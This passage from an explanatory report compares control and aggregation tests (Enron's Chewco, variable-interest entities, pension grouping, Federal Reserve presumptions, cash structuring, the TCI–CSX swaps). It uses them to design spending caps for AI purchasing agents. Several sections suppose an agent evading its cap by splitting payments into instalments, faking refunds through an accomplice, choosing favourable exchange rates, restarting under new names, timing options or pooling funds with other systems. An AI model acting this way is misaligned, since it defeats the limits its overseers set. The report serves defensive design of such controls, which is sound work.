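Kopper invested about $125,000 of the equity. Enron found no outside investor for the rest, so Barclays lent it. The documents called the notes "certificates" and the interest "yield" so that the bank could record a loan while Enron and Chewco recorded equity. Barclays then demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, and JEDI paid it. That part of the equity was never at risk, which left at most $4.9 million, or about 1.3 percent of Chewco's total capital.

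It was less clear whether Chewco met the control condition. Kopper ran Chewco, but he was not a senior officer of Enron, so his control may not have counted as Enron's. Powers and colleagues called the accounting test for control "subjective" and did not settle the question. The equity percentage was enough to decide the case. Relying on a percentage was also the convention's weakness, because another $6.6 million of genuine outside money would have met the equity condition and left Enron's position almost unchanged.

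In November 2001 Enron restated its accounts to include Chewco and JEDI, along with part of another partnership, LJM1, that had failed the same 3 percent test. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction due to Chewco and JEDI | Total reduction, with LJM1 | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 133 | 561 |
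| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 248 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 99 | 628 |

According to Oil and Gas Investor's *Enron's SPEs, Andersen, SEC and FASB*, Joseph Berardino, the chief executive of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave a different explanation for each error. He said the auditors had made a professional judgement about the smaller entity that turned out to be wrong, and had apparently not received critical information about Chewco. Andersen said it had not known of the cash security, although papers on the $6.6 million existed and an Enron officer had signed one of them.

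### The variable-interest test

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, issued a new test for consolidation in early 2003. Deloitte traces it to the late 1990s, when companies began to design entities in which different parties held the votes and bore the economic risks. A test based on votes could not identify the party that bore the risk.

FASB called these structures variable interest entities. An entity qualifies if its equity is too small to finance its activities without further support, or if its shareholders as a group lack a normal owner's position. Under the definition that PwC reproduces, this means they lack at least one of power over the entity's most important activities, the obligation to absorb its losses, and the right to its remaining profits.

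The party that has to consolidate such an entity is the "primary beneficiary". FASB's *ASU 2015-02* (2015) requires that this party have power over the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance, and that it face losses or benefits that could be significant to the entity. It may be a lender or guarantor that owns no shares. Enron would probably have met both conditions for Chewco even if the outside equity had been raised to 3 percent, since it guaranteed most of the debt and managed JEDI, Chewco's main investment.

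### Companies with the same owners

Two companies can have the same controller without either controlling the other. A restaurant owner might employ managers through one company with a generous pension plan and waiters through another with none. To prevent this, US pension law treats all employees of businesses under common control as working for a single employer. *Choice of Entity Corner*, a tax column, calls this provision probably the most expansive of the grouping rules.

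The law recognises two main patterns. In a parent-subsidiary group, a parent owns at least 80 percent of the votes or value of at least one other company, and group members own at least 80 percent of each of the rest, under the U.S. Code's *26 USC 1563*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *26 CFR § 1.414(c)-2* defines a "brother-sister" group, in which the same five or fewer individuals, estates or trusts must pass two tests:

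- Together they own at least 80 percent of each company.
- Together they own more than 50 percent of each company, counting each person's stake only to the extent that it is identical in all of them.

The second test uses each person's smallest stake in any of the companies:

identical ownership = the sum, over the owners, of each owner's smallest stake.

Suppose P owns 60 percent of company A and 30 percent of B, and Q owns the rest of both. P's smaller stake is 30 percent and Q's is 40 percent, for a total of 70 percent, so A and B form a group. If P owned 90 percent of A and 10 percent of B, each owner's smaller stake would be 10 percent, for a total of 20 percent, and the companies would count as separate employers.

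Until 1982 the Treasury counted everyone's shares towards the 80 percent, including those of people with a stake in only one of the companies. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Vogel Fertilizer*. According to Tax Notes, a person's shares now count only if that person owns shares in every company in the group. If P owns 78 percent of A and 90 percent of B, and Q owns 22 percent of A but nothing in B, Q's shares do not count. P's 78 percent of A is below 80 percent, so the companies are not a group.

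Congress makes companies in the same group share certain tax benefits, so that an owner cannot multiply them by splitting one business into several. The tests are looser for this purpose, and under *26 CFR § 1.1563-1* (2012) five or fewer people need only pass the 50 percent test.

Accountants have no comparable formula. Bloomberg Tax's *US Accounting Board to Tackle Thorny ‘Common Control’ Definition* (2026) reported in January that FASB had started a project to define "common control", a term that appears throughout its rules but not in their glossary.

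### The Federal Reserve's presumptions

A company that controls a bank comes under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Owning 25 percent of any class of voting shares establishes control. Below that level, control depends on whether the investor has a "controlling influence" over management or policies, a test that used to leave investors unsure whether they had control. In 2020 the Federal Reserve turned much of that judgement into a published list of presumptions of control, to make its decisions more transparent.

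The list has three levels of voting ownership, and the more votes an investor holds, the fewer other ties it may have (Shearman & Sterling, *Federal Reserve Board Adopts Final Control Regulation*, 2020). The table gives the main ties that trigger a presumption of control at each level, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021).

| Tie between investor and target | 5% of votes or more | 10% or more | 15% or more |
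|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's representatives on the target's board | 25% of seats | 25% of seats | 25% of seats, or the chair |
| Investor's people in senior management | Two, or the chief executive | Two, or the chief executive | One |
| Business between them, as a share of the target's yearly revenue or expenses | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Business that is not on market terms | No presumption | Any | Any |

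An investor is presumed to control a target, whatever its share of the votes, if it holds a third of the target's total equity, runs the target under a management contract or consolidates the target in its own accounts. Another presumption covers investors that sell down to escape. An investor that had control through its votes within the past two years, and still has at least 15 percent, is usually presumed to have kept control.

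An investor with 12 percent of a bank's votes, whose business provides 6 percent of the bank's revenue, triggers the presumption of control. If the investor cut its votes to 9 percent, the limit on business would rise to 10 percent of revenue, and the regulation would presume that the investor did not control the bank, unless some other tie triggered a presumption of control.

Neither presumption is final. The investor can submit written evidence about its relationships with the bank, including copies of agreements, and the Federal Reserve can find control based on other facts. The numerical thresholds determine who has to produce evidence, but officials decide disputed cases.

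### Which facts are on record

The tests differ in how much they leave to judgement. The table sorts the facts that each one needs, assuming complete records.

| Test | Recorded facts | Matters of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| IFRS 10 | Votes and who holds them, shareholder agreements, options and their dates, past turnout | Which activities matter most, whether a right is usable in practice, who is acting for whom |
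| 3 percent convention | Amount and source of the outside equity, guarantees, cash security | Whether the outside owner has control |
| Variable-interest test | Loans, guarantees, fees, management contracts | Which activities matter most, whether losses or benefits could be significant |
| Brother-sister group | Each owner's stake in each company, family ties | The value of the shares, if the companies have several classes |
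| Federal Reserve presumptions | Votes, board seats, managers' other jobs, revenue, consolidated accounts | Whether business is on market terms, how much influence a contract gives, any evidence in reply |

A program could apply the brother-sister test with almost no human help, and could flag most of the Federal Reserve's presumptions. One of those presumptions depends on whether the investor consolidates the target in its accounts. A program can read this from the accounts, but an accountant must first decide whether the investor should consolidate the target.

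### Missed control and wrongly presumed control

Fixed ownership thresholds can miss obvious common control. In *Controlled groups* (1999), a discussion on a forum for pension practitioners, someone asked about two companies with the same 21 owners in the same proportions. A respondent advised applying the rules mechanically. Because no five owners together held 80 percent, the companies were not a brother-sister group, though another pension rule might still link them if they worked together.

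Tests can also indicate control where there is little or none. The Journal of Accountancy (2016) described a rule that required some managers to count the interests of related companies under common control as their own, so a manager could have to consolidate an entity in which it had almost no economic interest. FASB proposed changing the rule. Under the guidance in Deloitte's *Decision-Maker or Service-Provider Fees*, a manager counts only its proportionate share, so a manager that owns 20 percent of a related company with a 40 percent interest in the entity counts 8 percent.

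Private companies complained that the variable-interest test was costly and hard to apply to arrangements such as one business leasing a building from another with the same owner. FM magazine's *FASB issues proposal for consolidation of VIEs* reported a plan to let private companies skip the test for entities under common control, and FASB adopted an exemption in 2018.

The Federal Reserve received a similar complaint before it finished its rule. Davis Polk (2019) argued that Congress meant actual control when it added the "controlling influence" test in 1970, and that the proposed presumptions should reflect this. On this view, an investor with 5 percent of the votes and a few business ties may influence a bank without controlling it.

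The tests also differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under IFRS 10, an investor does not have control if the evidence leaves doubt. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, an investor that crosses a threshold is presumed to have control until it shows otherwise. For an AI budget, failing to recognize control leaves money outside the cap, while wrongly presuming it blocks legitimate purchases until someone reviews them. The Federal Reserve's approach is safer if the budget guards against a system gathering resources unnoticed. It is harder to justify for an ordinary office spending limit, where a missed account may do little harm and frequent false alarms would encourage staff to switch the limit off.

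### Two AI systems with one operator

Suppose one company operates two purchasing agents, each with a $10,000 cap. Nobody owns shares in an AI system, but the operator directs both agents, so a rule modelled on the brother-sister test would put them in one group with one $10,000 cap. This would stop the operator from getting a larger allowance by starting more agents. But it would also group unrelated agents, so if a firm ran 500 agents for 500 customers, one customer's purchases could use up everyone's allowance.

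Under IFRS 10, an investor must count the rights of its "de facto agents", parties that act on its behalf with or without a contract. If one purchasing agent can direct another to act for it, the second is its de facto agent, and the second agent's money would count towards the first agent's cap.

The case is less clear if only the operator can instruct the systems. The old wording of IFRS 10 made a party a de facto agent of an investor if whoever directed the investor could also direct that party to act on the investor's behalf. An operator can do that with any two of its systems. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on accounting, recommended in its *Annual Improvements to IFRS Accounting Standards* reconsidering whether the test should depend on a common controller in this way. The amended text, in the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Improvements to IFRS Accounting Standards—Volume 11*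 (2024), weakens the link. For accounting years that begin on or after 1 January 2026, such a party only "might" be a de facto agent, and the accountant has to judge how the parties interact.

None of these rules would link two systems that have different operators but decide on their own to pool their money. A designer could adapt the Federal Reserve's method and presume that two systems act together, whoever operates them, if they share the key to a wallet or if one pays more than a tenth of the other's costs. The operators could rebut the presumption with logs showing that neither system directs the other's spending.

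## Splitting a large amount into small ones

Attribution decides whose money counts toward a limit, but it doesn't stop one person from splitting a large sum when the limit applies to each payment separately. US cash-reporting law addresses splitting in two ways. One rule combines a customer's transactions over a day, regardless of why the customer made several. Another makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report.

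The reports go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. A bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to FinCEN, the bureau of the US Treasury that collects financial intelligence. The customer pays nothing and the transaction goes ahead. The report only gives investigators a record to check if they later suspect drug dealing or tax evasion. An ordinary check for the same amount doesn't trigger a report, because the rule covers only coins and paper money.

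### Adding up one day's cash

Suppose a shop owner deposits $4,000 in cash at one branch of a bank on Monday morning, $4,000 at a second branch at noon, and another $4,000 at the first branch before it closes. Each deposit is below the $10,000 reporting threshold, but the bank has to report them as a single transaction of $12,000. The eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. The bank must combine transactions if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count toward the next business day.

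The bank keeps separate totals for cash in and cash out. If it subtracted one from the other, a customer could deposit $12,000, withdraw $12,000 and have a total of zero.

The shop owner could avoid the report by splitting the amount across several days or banks. The table compares the existing rule with two broader ones a legislator might write. Each cell gives the largest total the rule would produce.

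| Three cash deposits of $4,000 | One business day, one bank (the law) | Any seven days, one bank | Any seven days, all banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, at two branches of one bank | $12,000: report | $12,000: report | $12,000: report |
| Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, at one bank | $4,000 | $12,000: report | $12,000: report |
| Monday, at three banks | $4,000 | $4,000 | $12,000: report |
| Three Mondays in a row, at one bank | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

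A longer interval would produce more reports about ordinary takings. Under the seven-day rule, a café that banks $2,000 every evening would reach $12,000 on the sixth day and be reported repeatedly. Adding up deposits across banks would require the banks to share their records, or a central office to collect records of every cash deposit in the country. A customer could still avoid either rule by waiting longer between deposits.

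The existing duty to report also depends on what the financial institution knows. FinCEN considered a customer who gave cash to one agent of a money-transfer company and then, on the same day, gave $7,000 to another agent for the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the company knew about both, and the company's knowledge determines whether it must report. The casino version, in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, is more explicit. A casino counts as knowing what its employees learn at work, including from examining its books and logs.

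Pension law uses ownership percentages to group companies with the same owner, but banks start by presuming that separately incorporated businesses are independent. According to FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, a bank adds their cash transactions together if it finds that they do not operate separately, for example because they share staff and an address or because one repeatedly pays another's expenses. FinCEN had earlier ruled on a case in which the owner of three companies regularly paid the bills of some from the account of another.

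### The offence of structuring

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, which Congress enacted in 1986, makes it a crime to structure a transaction with one or more financial institutions for the purpose of evading the reporting rule. Under the regulations, structuring can involve any amount, any number of institutions and any number of days. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

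A shop owner who has $12,000 in cash and deposits $4,000 on each of three days to keep the bank from filing a report commits a crime. An owner who makes the same deposits because customers paid $4,000 each day does nothing wrong, though the bank records might look identical.

The rules on carrying cash across the US border combine a daily threshold and a purpose test in one definition, which appears in BankersOnline's *Part 1010*. Amounts count together if they total more than $10,000 on one calendar day, or over any number of days if the purpose is to evade the reporting requirement. A program could apply the daily threshold to a list of dates and amounts, but the purpose test requires somebody to find out why the traveller made several trips.

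### Ratzlaf's cashier's checks

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments of more than $10,000, but not payments by cashier's check (a check that a bank draws on its own funds). The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks.

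Banks have to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf bought checks for $9,500 each at different banks. He paid off $76,000 of the debt this way. When he and his wife tried to buy one each at the same bank and learned that the bank would have to report it, they cancelled.

A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring after finding that he knew about the banks' duty to report and had set out to evade it. The trial judge had told the jurors that they didn't need to decide whether he knew that splitting the money was illegal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the jury did need to decide this, and reversed the conviction.

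The majority relied on the penalty provision, which at the time covered only a person "willfully violating" the law. Because the offence already required a purpose of evading the report, the justices reasoned that "willfully" must also require knowledge that structuring was unlawful. They also said that structuring is not always sinister. A business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and others might keep their deposits small because they fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The Court had made a similar point in 1873 about a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more, saying that someone who paid a $20 debt with two $10 checks avoided the duty lawfully.

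The four dissenters thought that splitting cash to evade the report was already wilful. They reasoned that anyone who does so must know that the law regulates large cash transactions, and so has had fair warning. They also predicted that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority answered that juries could infer a defendant's knowledge from conduct, as they do in other cases.

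The dissenters' prediction soon proved right for pending cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. Investigators had rarely collected evidence of what suspects knew about the law, so prosecutors had to drop many cases, and people already convicted began to challenge their convictions. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement eight months after the ruling. Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant knew about the bank's duty to report and split the transactions to evade it, both of which the jury had found in Ratzlaf's case.

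### Seizures of lawfully earned money

Since the 1994 change, the business owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of an audit commits a crime, even if she earned the money legally and paid her taxes. The government can also take the money through civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against property that doesn't require a conviction. In fiscal years 2012 to 2015, the criminal investigation division of the IRS, the US tax authority, used civil forfeiture to seize assets worth $130.6 million in 649 investigations in which structuring was the main legal basis.

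The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, reviewed a random sample of the cases from the first three of those years. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) reported on the 278 cases in which the auditors could tell where the money came from:

| Finding | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal source, or some illegal activity besides structuring | 26 | 9% |
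| Legal source, with a tax violation | 21 | 8% |
| Legal source, with no sign of other illegal activity or tax evasion | 231 | 83% |

In the last group, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Most of the owners ran businesses that take a lot of cash, such as restaurants and gas stations.

Investigators justified seizures mainly by the pattern of deposits and withdrawals, and generally interviewed the owner after the seizure. In 54 cases the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered it. Only one owner with lawfully earned money pursued the case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

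Some of these owners had engaged in structuring, which is an offence even when the money was lawfully earned. TIGTA thought many of the patterns were compelling and might point to tax avoidance. On these figures, though, the forfeiture programme mostly caught people with no proven connection to the crimes the reports are meant to expose.

In October 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, barring exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such seizures, already declining, fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in 2015. After the audit, the division's chief, quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, pointed out that the Bank Secrecy Act does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. By then the IRS had invited past owners to ask for their money back and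 received 454 petitions.

A later administration could have reversed the policy. Money Laundering News (2017) described a bipartisan bill, the RESPECT Act, that would make the restriction permanent, and Congress enacted a version of it in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to hide another crime. The law did not change the offence itself.

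### Clusters just below the threshold

Economists call an unusual number of transactions just below a threshold "bunching". They measure it by comparing the number there with the number expected from the counts at nearby amounts. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 cash deposits of between $8,000 and $9,000 in a year, and 800 of between $10,000 and $11,000. If the numbers fall off smoothly, there should be about 900 between $9,000 and $10,000. If there are 2,000, something has drawn about 1,100 extra deposits to just below $10,000.

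TIGTA's audit doesn't measure this, because it began with cases that investigators had already picked for their patterns. But it does give some idea of how strongly such a pattern indicates other crime. Even among patterns suspicious enough to justify a seizure, the auditors found a tax violation or other illegal activity in only 47 of 278 cases, or about one in six. This may be an underestimate, because investigators often seized the money and settled quickly instead of looking further.

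The ordinary reports can't reveal bunching either, because banks file them only for amounts above the threshold. Counting deposits of $9,500 requires the banks' own records or a lower reporting threshold.

FinCEN has lowered the reporting threshold for cash transactions in some areas near the Mexican border to combat money laundering by drug cartels. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025) describes the first order, from March 2025, which required money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions of more than $200. Businesses challenged the order, and a federal court temporarily blocked it. In September 2025, FinCEN replaced it with an order covering amounts from $1,000 to $10,000.

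The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), covers parts of Texas and New Mexico and runs until 1 March 2027. Court injunctions still exempt some Texas businesses.

A lower threshold makes splitting more work. Under the national rule, someone can move $30,000 in three transactions of exactly $10,000 without any single one triggering a report. With reports required from $1,000 upwards, they need 31 transactions, and under the $200 order they would have needed 150. But the new threshold gives people a reason to stay just below $1,000, and FinCEN has asked businesses to report customers who do so. The businesses also have to report every customer who cashes a $1,200 paycheck.

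The national threshold remains $10,000. Inflation has greatly reduced its value since the 1970s, and banks complain about the number of reports. In January 2026 a House committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill that would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The U.S. Congress' *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), a Senate bill, would make a similar change. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury was considering higher thresholds for banks' long-standing customers.

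In testimony to a House subcommittee, Court (2026) called for the more basic change of ending the aggregation requirement. A customer could then make three $9,000 deposits at one counter in one afternoon without a report. Structuring would presumably remain a crime, but the authorities would have to prove the customer's purpose in cases where the total deposited is now enough to require a report.

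### A rolling total for an AI agent

The bank's daily total restarts every business day, so a customer can deposit $9,000 on Monday afternoon and $9,000 on Tuesday morning without a report. A rolling total has no such gap. It covers a fixed period that ends at the present moment, such as the last seven days:

rolling total at time *t* = the sum of all payments made between *t* − *w* and *t*, where *w* is the length of the window.

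A payment gate can check and apply a cap on this rolling total as easily as a cap on a lifetime total. It only needs to check when a payment is requested, because between payments the total can only fall, as old payments drop out of the window.

Suppose the purchasing agent tries to buy its $30,000 server in four instalments of $7,500. With a cap of $10,000 in any seven days, the gate allows the first instalment and blocks the second. A week after the first instalment, it no longer counts toward the cap, and the second goes through. The agent owns the server after three weeks. If it used the full allowance every week, it would spend $520,000 a year.

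A designer who wants to limit total spending therefore has to count every payment since the agent started. A time window suits a different aim, such as giving people time to notice unusual spending before it grows large. An agent can have both limits, such as $10,000 in any seven days and $50,000 over its lifetime. Tax courts sometimes treat a series of planned steps as one transaction, which would catch the four instalments however long the window was, but a court then has to decide what the parties planned.

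A designer also has to choose the unit in which to measure the total. The cash rule does not cover ordinary checks, and a total that covers only dollar payments would miss cryptocurrency or prepaid credit with a cloud provider. Converting everything into dollars requires a fixed source and time for exchange rates, or an agent could pick the rate that made its payment look smallest. Computing power is easy to record in processor-hours, but a new processor can do far more work in an hour than an old one. Refunds also need a rule. If they reduce the total, an agent could pay an accomplice $9,000 and regain its allowance when the accomplice sent back $9,000 from another account as a supposed refund.

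The total also has to be tied to the right party, because an operator can reset a total tied to an account name by restarting the agent under a new name. A subagent's payments have to count toward the total of the agent that started it, so each payment needs a label identifying that agent. This works only for recorded subagents. Finding accounts that nobody has linked to the agent requires investigation.

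An agent that uses several payment services raises the same problem as a customer with several banks, because each service has a record of only the payments it handles. The services could share one ledger and check every payment against it. If they can't, the designer can divide the cap among them. Three services with a limit of $3,333 each can't let through more than $9,999 in total in any window, but the agent could no longer make a single $5,000 purchase.

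## Groups, nominees and contracts that give benefit without title

A shared ledger covers only the accounts that somebody has linked to an agent. It misses a server that the agent hires someone to buy and keep at home, and a contract that pays the agent when someone else's property rises in value. US securities law deals with both, because investors who want to take over a company have reason to hide how much of its stock they control or could obtain.

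Congress passed the main statute, the Williams Act, in 1968, after bidders had begun taking over companies by offering cash directly to shareholders, who knew little about the bidders. Its section 13(d) requires anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to file a public report naming the owner, the source of the money and the purpose of the purchase. As with reports of large cash deposits, filing does not block the transaction, and the owner can keep buying.

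### Power to vote, power to sell, and options

The statute doesn't define "beneficial owner", but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does in Rule 13d-3, *Determination of beneficial owner*. Under the rule, people beneficially own a share if they have the power to vote or sell it, or to direct someone else to do so, even if they share that power with others. The power can come from a contract, an informal understanding or a relationship. A fund manager who decides how to vote clients' shares therefore beneficially owns them, even though the clients receive all the profits.

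Investors also count as owning shares that they have a right to acquire within 60 days, for example by exercising an option. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and an investor owns 3 million and has options to buy 3 million new ones next month. The investor counts as owning 6 million of 103 million shares, or 5.8 percent, and has to report. Other shareholders don't count the new shares when calculating their own percentages, because the company hasn't issued them yet.

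An option that the investor can't exercise for a year normally doesn't count until 60 days before it becomes exercisable. But it counts at once if the investor bought it with the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control of the company.

A program could apply the 60-day test to an AI agent's options, since the contracts state their dates. But the agent could buy an option on 1,000 processors that requires 61 days' notice, and the processors wouldn't count toward its total until it gave notice. A designer can close this gap by counting every option from the day of purchase. The option would then count as 1,000 processors toward a cap on computing power. Only its price would count toward a cap on spending, and the price of the processors would be added if the agent bought them.

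### Holders who act together

Three funds that each own 2 percent of a company do not have to report their stakes under section 13(d). If they act together to acquire, hold or sell the company's shares, the section treats them as one person with 6 percent. The group's total includes all the shares its members own when it forms and any they buy later. Sales between members do not add to the total.

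According to the SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), investors can form a group without a written agreement if they informally coordinate towards a common purpose. Courts have inferred such coordination from strategy meetings, patterns of coordinated purchases and attempts to recruit others. Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove that two investors formed a group.

Shareholders had worried that a broad definition would stop them from talking to each other, so the SEC published answers to common questions. Shareholders don't form a group just by discussing the company, meeting its managers together or jointly submitting a non-binding proposal. They also don't join an activist's group by announcing that they will vote for the activist's candidates. However, an investor who will soon have to file a report may form a group by telling others about the upcoming filing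 to get them to buy, if they buy as a direct result.

### Swaps on 14 percent of a railroad

In late 2006 a hedge fund, The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), decided that CSX, one of the largest US railroads, would be worth more with different policies and perhaps different managers. It began by entering total return swaps instead of buying shares. In a total return swap, a bank pays an investor what the investor would have gained by owning certain shares, and the investor pays the bank interest as if it had borrowed the price of the shares.

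Suppose a swap covers 1 million shares at $40 each, so the investor pays interest on $40 million. Over a year, the interest rate is 5 percent and the company pays a dividend of 50 cents a share. If the share price rises to $44, the bank owes the investor $4.5 million and the investor owes the bank $2 million. If the price falls to $36, the investor owes $6 million and the bank owes only the $500,000 in dividends. The bank usually protects itself by buying 1 million shares, so that its gains on them cover what it owes. TCI's swaps were cash-settled, so they would end in a payment of money and gave TCI no right to the banks' shares.

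According to Judge Lewis Kaplan's opinion in *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP*, TCI's swaps covered 1.7 percent of CSX's shares at the end of October 2006, 8.8 percent at the end of the year and about 14 percent by the end of March 2007. In mid-February, when the swaps covered 13.6 percent, TCI owned no CSX shares. It had spread the swaps among eight banks so that none of them would own more than 5 percent and have to report. At a conference that month, a TCI partner nevertheless told CSX managers that the fund "owned" 14 percent.

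In April, after CSX showed little interest in its proposals, TCI began replacing some of the swaps with shares. In December, TCI reported that it had formed a group with 3G, another hedge fund that had been buying CSX shares since February. The two funds then nominated candidates for five of the twelve board seats, and CSX sued them.

Kaplan ruled in June 2008. He saw persuasive arguments that TCI had power over the banks' shares, but he decided the case on a different part of the rule, 13d-3(b). That paragraph treats people as beneficial owners if they use a contract or other device to avoid that status as part of a plan to evade the reporting requirement. Kaplan found that TCI had done this, and that TCI and 3G had formed a group many months before they reported it. He ordered the funds not to break the reporting rules again, but held that precedent did not let him stop them from voting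 their shares.

### Judge Winter's objection

The three appeal judges disagreed about the swaps and left that question undecided. In 2011 they sent the case back for findings on whether TCI and 3G had formed a group to acquire, hold, vote or sell the shares they owned outright. Together those shares had passed 5 percent by 10 April 2007, so a group that existed then should have reported by 20 April, eight months before the funds did. Judge Ralph Winter (2011), in *CSX Corp. v. Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP*, agreed with sending the case back but argued separately that a cash-settled swap alone does not make an investor the owner of the bank's shares.

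Winter first argued that directing a vote or a sale requires some means of making the other party comply. TCI could predict that the banks would buy CSX shares, but it could not make them buy, keep, sell or vote the shares. Winter compared TCI to a newspaper columnist whose tips reliably lead readers to buy a stock, but who would not be considered the owner of their shares.

A Canadian case showed that a swap can give its holder little control over the underlying shares. The hedge fund Pershing Square sold its 5.3 million shares in Sears Canada and replaced them with cash-settled swaps, for tax reasons. Its counterparty, SunTrust, entered its own swap with the Bank of Nova Scotia, which bought the shares as a hedge. When a buyout offer came, Pershing opposed it and the Bank of Nova Scotia voted in favour.

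Winter also pointed out that when TCI wanted votes, it had to end swaps and buy shares at the market price, and so paid for both.

Winter accepted that TCI wanted to avoid a report. Its finance chief had said that swaps gave "the ability to purchase without disclosure". But investors may lawfully do many things to avoid a report, such as stopping at 4.9 percent. In Winter's view, a device should count under Rule 13d-3(b) only if it gives the investor substantially the ownership rights that matter for control, or ensures that the investor can get those rights on demand. An understanding with a bank about buying, voting or selling the shares it holds would meet this test, and would also make the bank and the investor a group.

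Kaplan had already given several reasons why the lack of a formal right might not settle the matter. Banks want repeat business and know how their clients would like them to vote. The parties to a cash-settled swap can agree at any time to settle it in shares. Even if they don't, the investor can choose when to end the swap, which leads the bank to sell its shares. Swaps also affect the vote when banks refuse to vote the shares they hold as protection. If 14 percent of the shares aren't voted, winning takes just over 43 percent of all shares instead of just over 50 percent.

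TCI thought the choice of bank mattered. In the autumn of 2007 it moved swaps on about 9 percent of CSX to Deutsche Bank and Citigroup, partly because it hoped they would vote its way. Winter replied that hoping for the banks' votes did not give TCI power over them. Some banks did not vote, and nobody could know how the previous owners of their shares would have voted.

TCI's switch to buying shares supports Winter's view, because a fund that already controlled the votes would not have needed to buy the shares. Kaplan's point about secrecy was stronger, because swaps let an investor build a large financial stake and prepare a campaign before other investors know enough to bid up the price.

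### Counting the contract whatever its purpose

Since June 2009, UK disclosure rules have required investors to count cash-settled contracts towards a reporting threshold of 3 percent of the votes, whether or not they seek influence and whether or not a bank has bought any shares. A swap counts in full. A cash-settled option counts according to how closely its value follows the share price. If a $1 rise in the share price adds 50 cents per share to the option's value, an option on 100 shares counts as 50 shares. Banks that hold such contracts only to serve clients are largely exempt.

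In 2010 Congress let the SEC count swaps as ownership, but only by making a rule after finding that they give rights comparable to ownership. In 2022 the SEC proposed to count some cash-settled derivatives if the holder wanted to influence control of the company, but it left out security-based swaps, the category that includes swaps on a single company's shares such as TCI's. Supporters wanted the market to see hidden positions. Opponents replied that the contracts give no say over the shares, and that holders would have to do a complex calculation every day.

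In its 2023 amendments, the SEC dropped the proposal and issued guidance instead. A holder of a cash-settled derivative may still be a beneficial owner in three situations: the contract or an understanding gives the holder power over votes or sales, the holder uses the contract in a plan to evade reporting, or the contract comes with a right to acquire the shares. The amendments also clarified that people who file the full 5 percent report must describe their cash-settled derivatives in it. Most investors now have five business days to file that report, down from ten calendar days.

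The table shows how the two countries treat the same positions for an investor who doesn't seek control of the company.

| Position | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Option on existing shares, usable next month | Counts | Counts |
| Option on existing shares, usable in a year | Does not count yet | Counts |
| Cash-settled swap, no understanding about the bank's shares | Does not count unless part of a plan to evade reporting | Counts |
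| Shares that a friend buys with the investor's money and keeps to order | Counts | Counts |

The UK rule is easier for a program to apply, because a swap contract records the number of shares it covers and nobody has to establish why the investor signed it. The rule also requires many investors who have no influence over the company to report, but the burden on them is small when they only have to make a filing.

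A budget blocks purchases, so counting too much toward it does more harm. A cash-settled swap on shares in a data-centre company pays an AI agent if the shares rise, but doesn't let it use the company's processors. The swap shouldn't count toward a cap on computing power unless the agent also has an understanding with the company about using the machines.

Swaps pose a different problem for a cap on money, because the agent can lose more than it has paid. If the purchasing agent pays a $5,000 deposit for a swap on $100,000 of shares, the payment gate records $5,000, which is within the $10,000 cap. But if the shares then fall by 20 percent, the agent loses $20,000, twice the cap. The gate could block contracts whose losses have no stated limit, and count the largest possible loss on any other contract against the cap when the agent signs it.

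### Nominees and hired people

Winter contrasted TCI's swaps with an ordinary nominee arrangement, in which an investor gives someone money to buy shares and that person keeps them in their own name, bears no risk and hands them over when told to. The investor owns these shares beneficially, even if a court would not enforce the arrangement.

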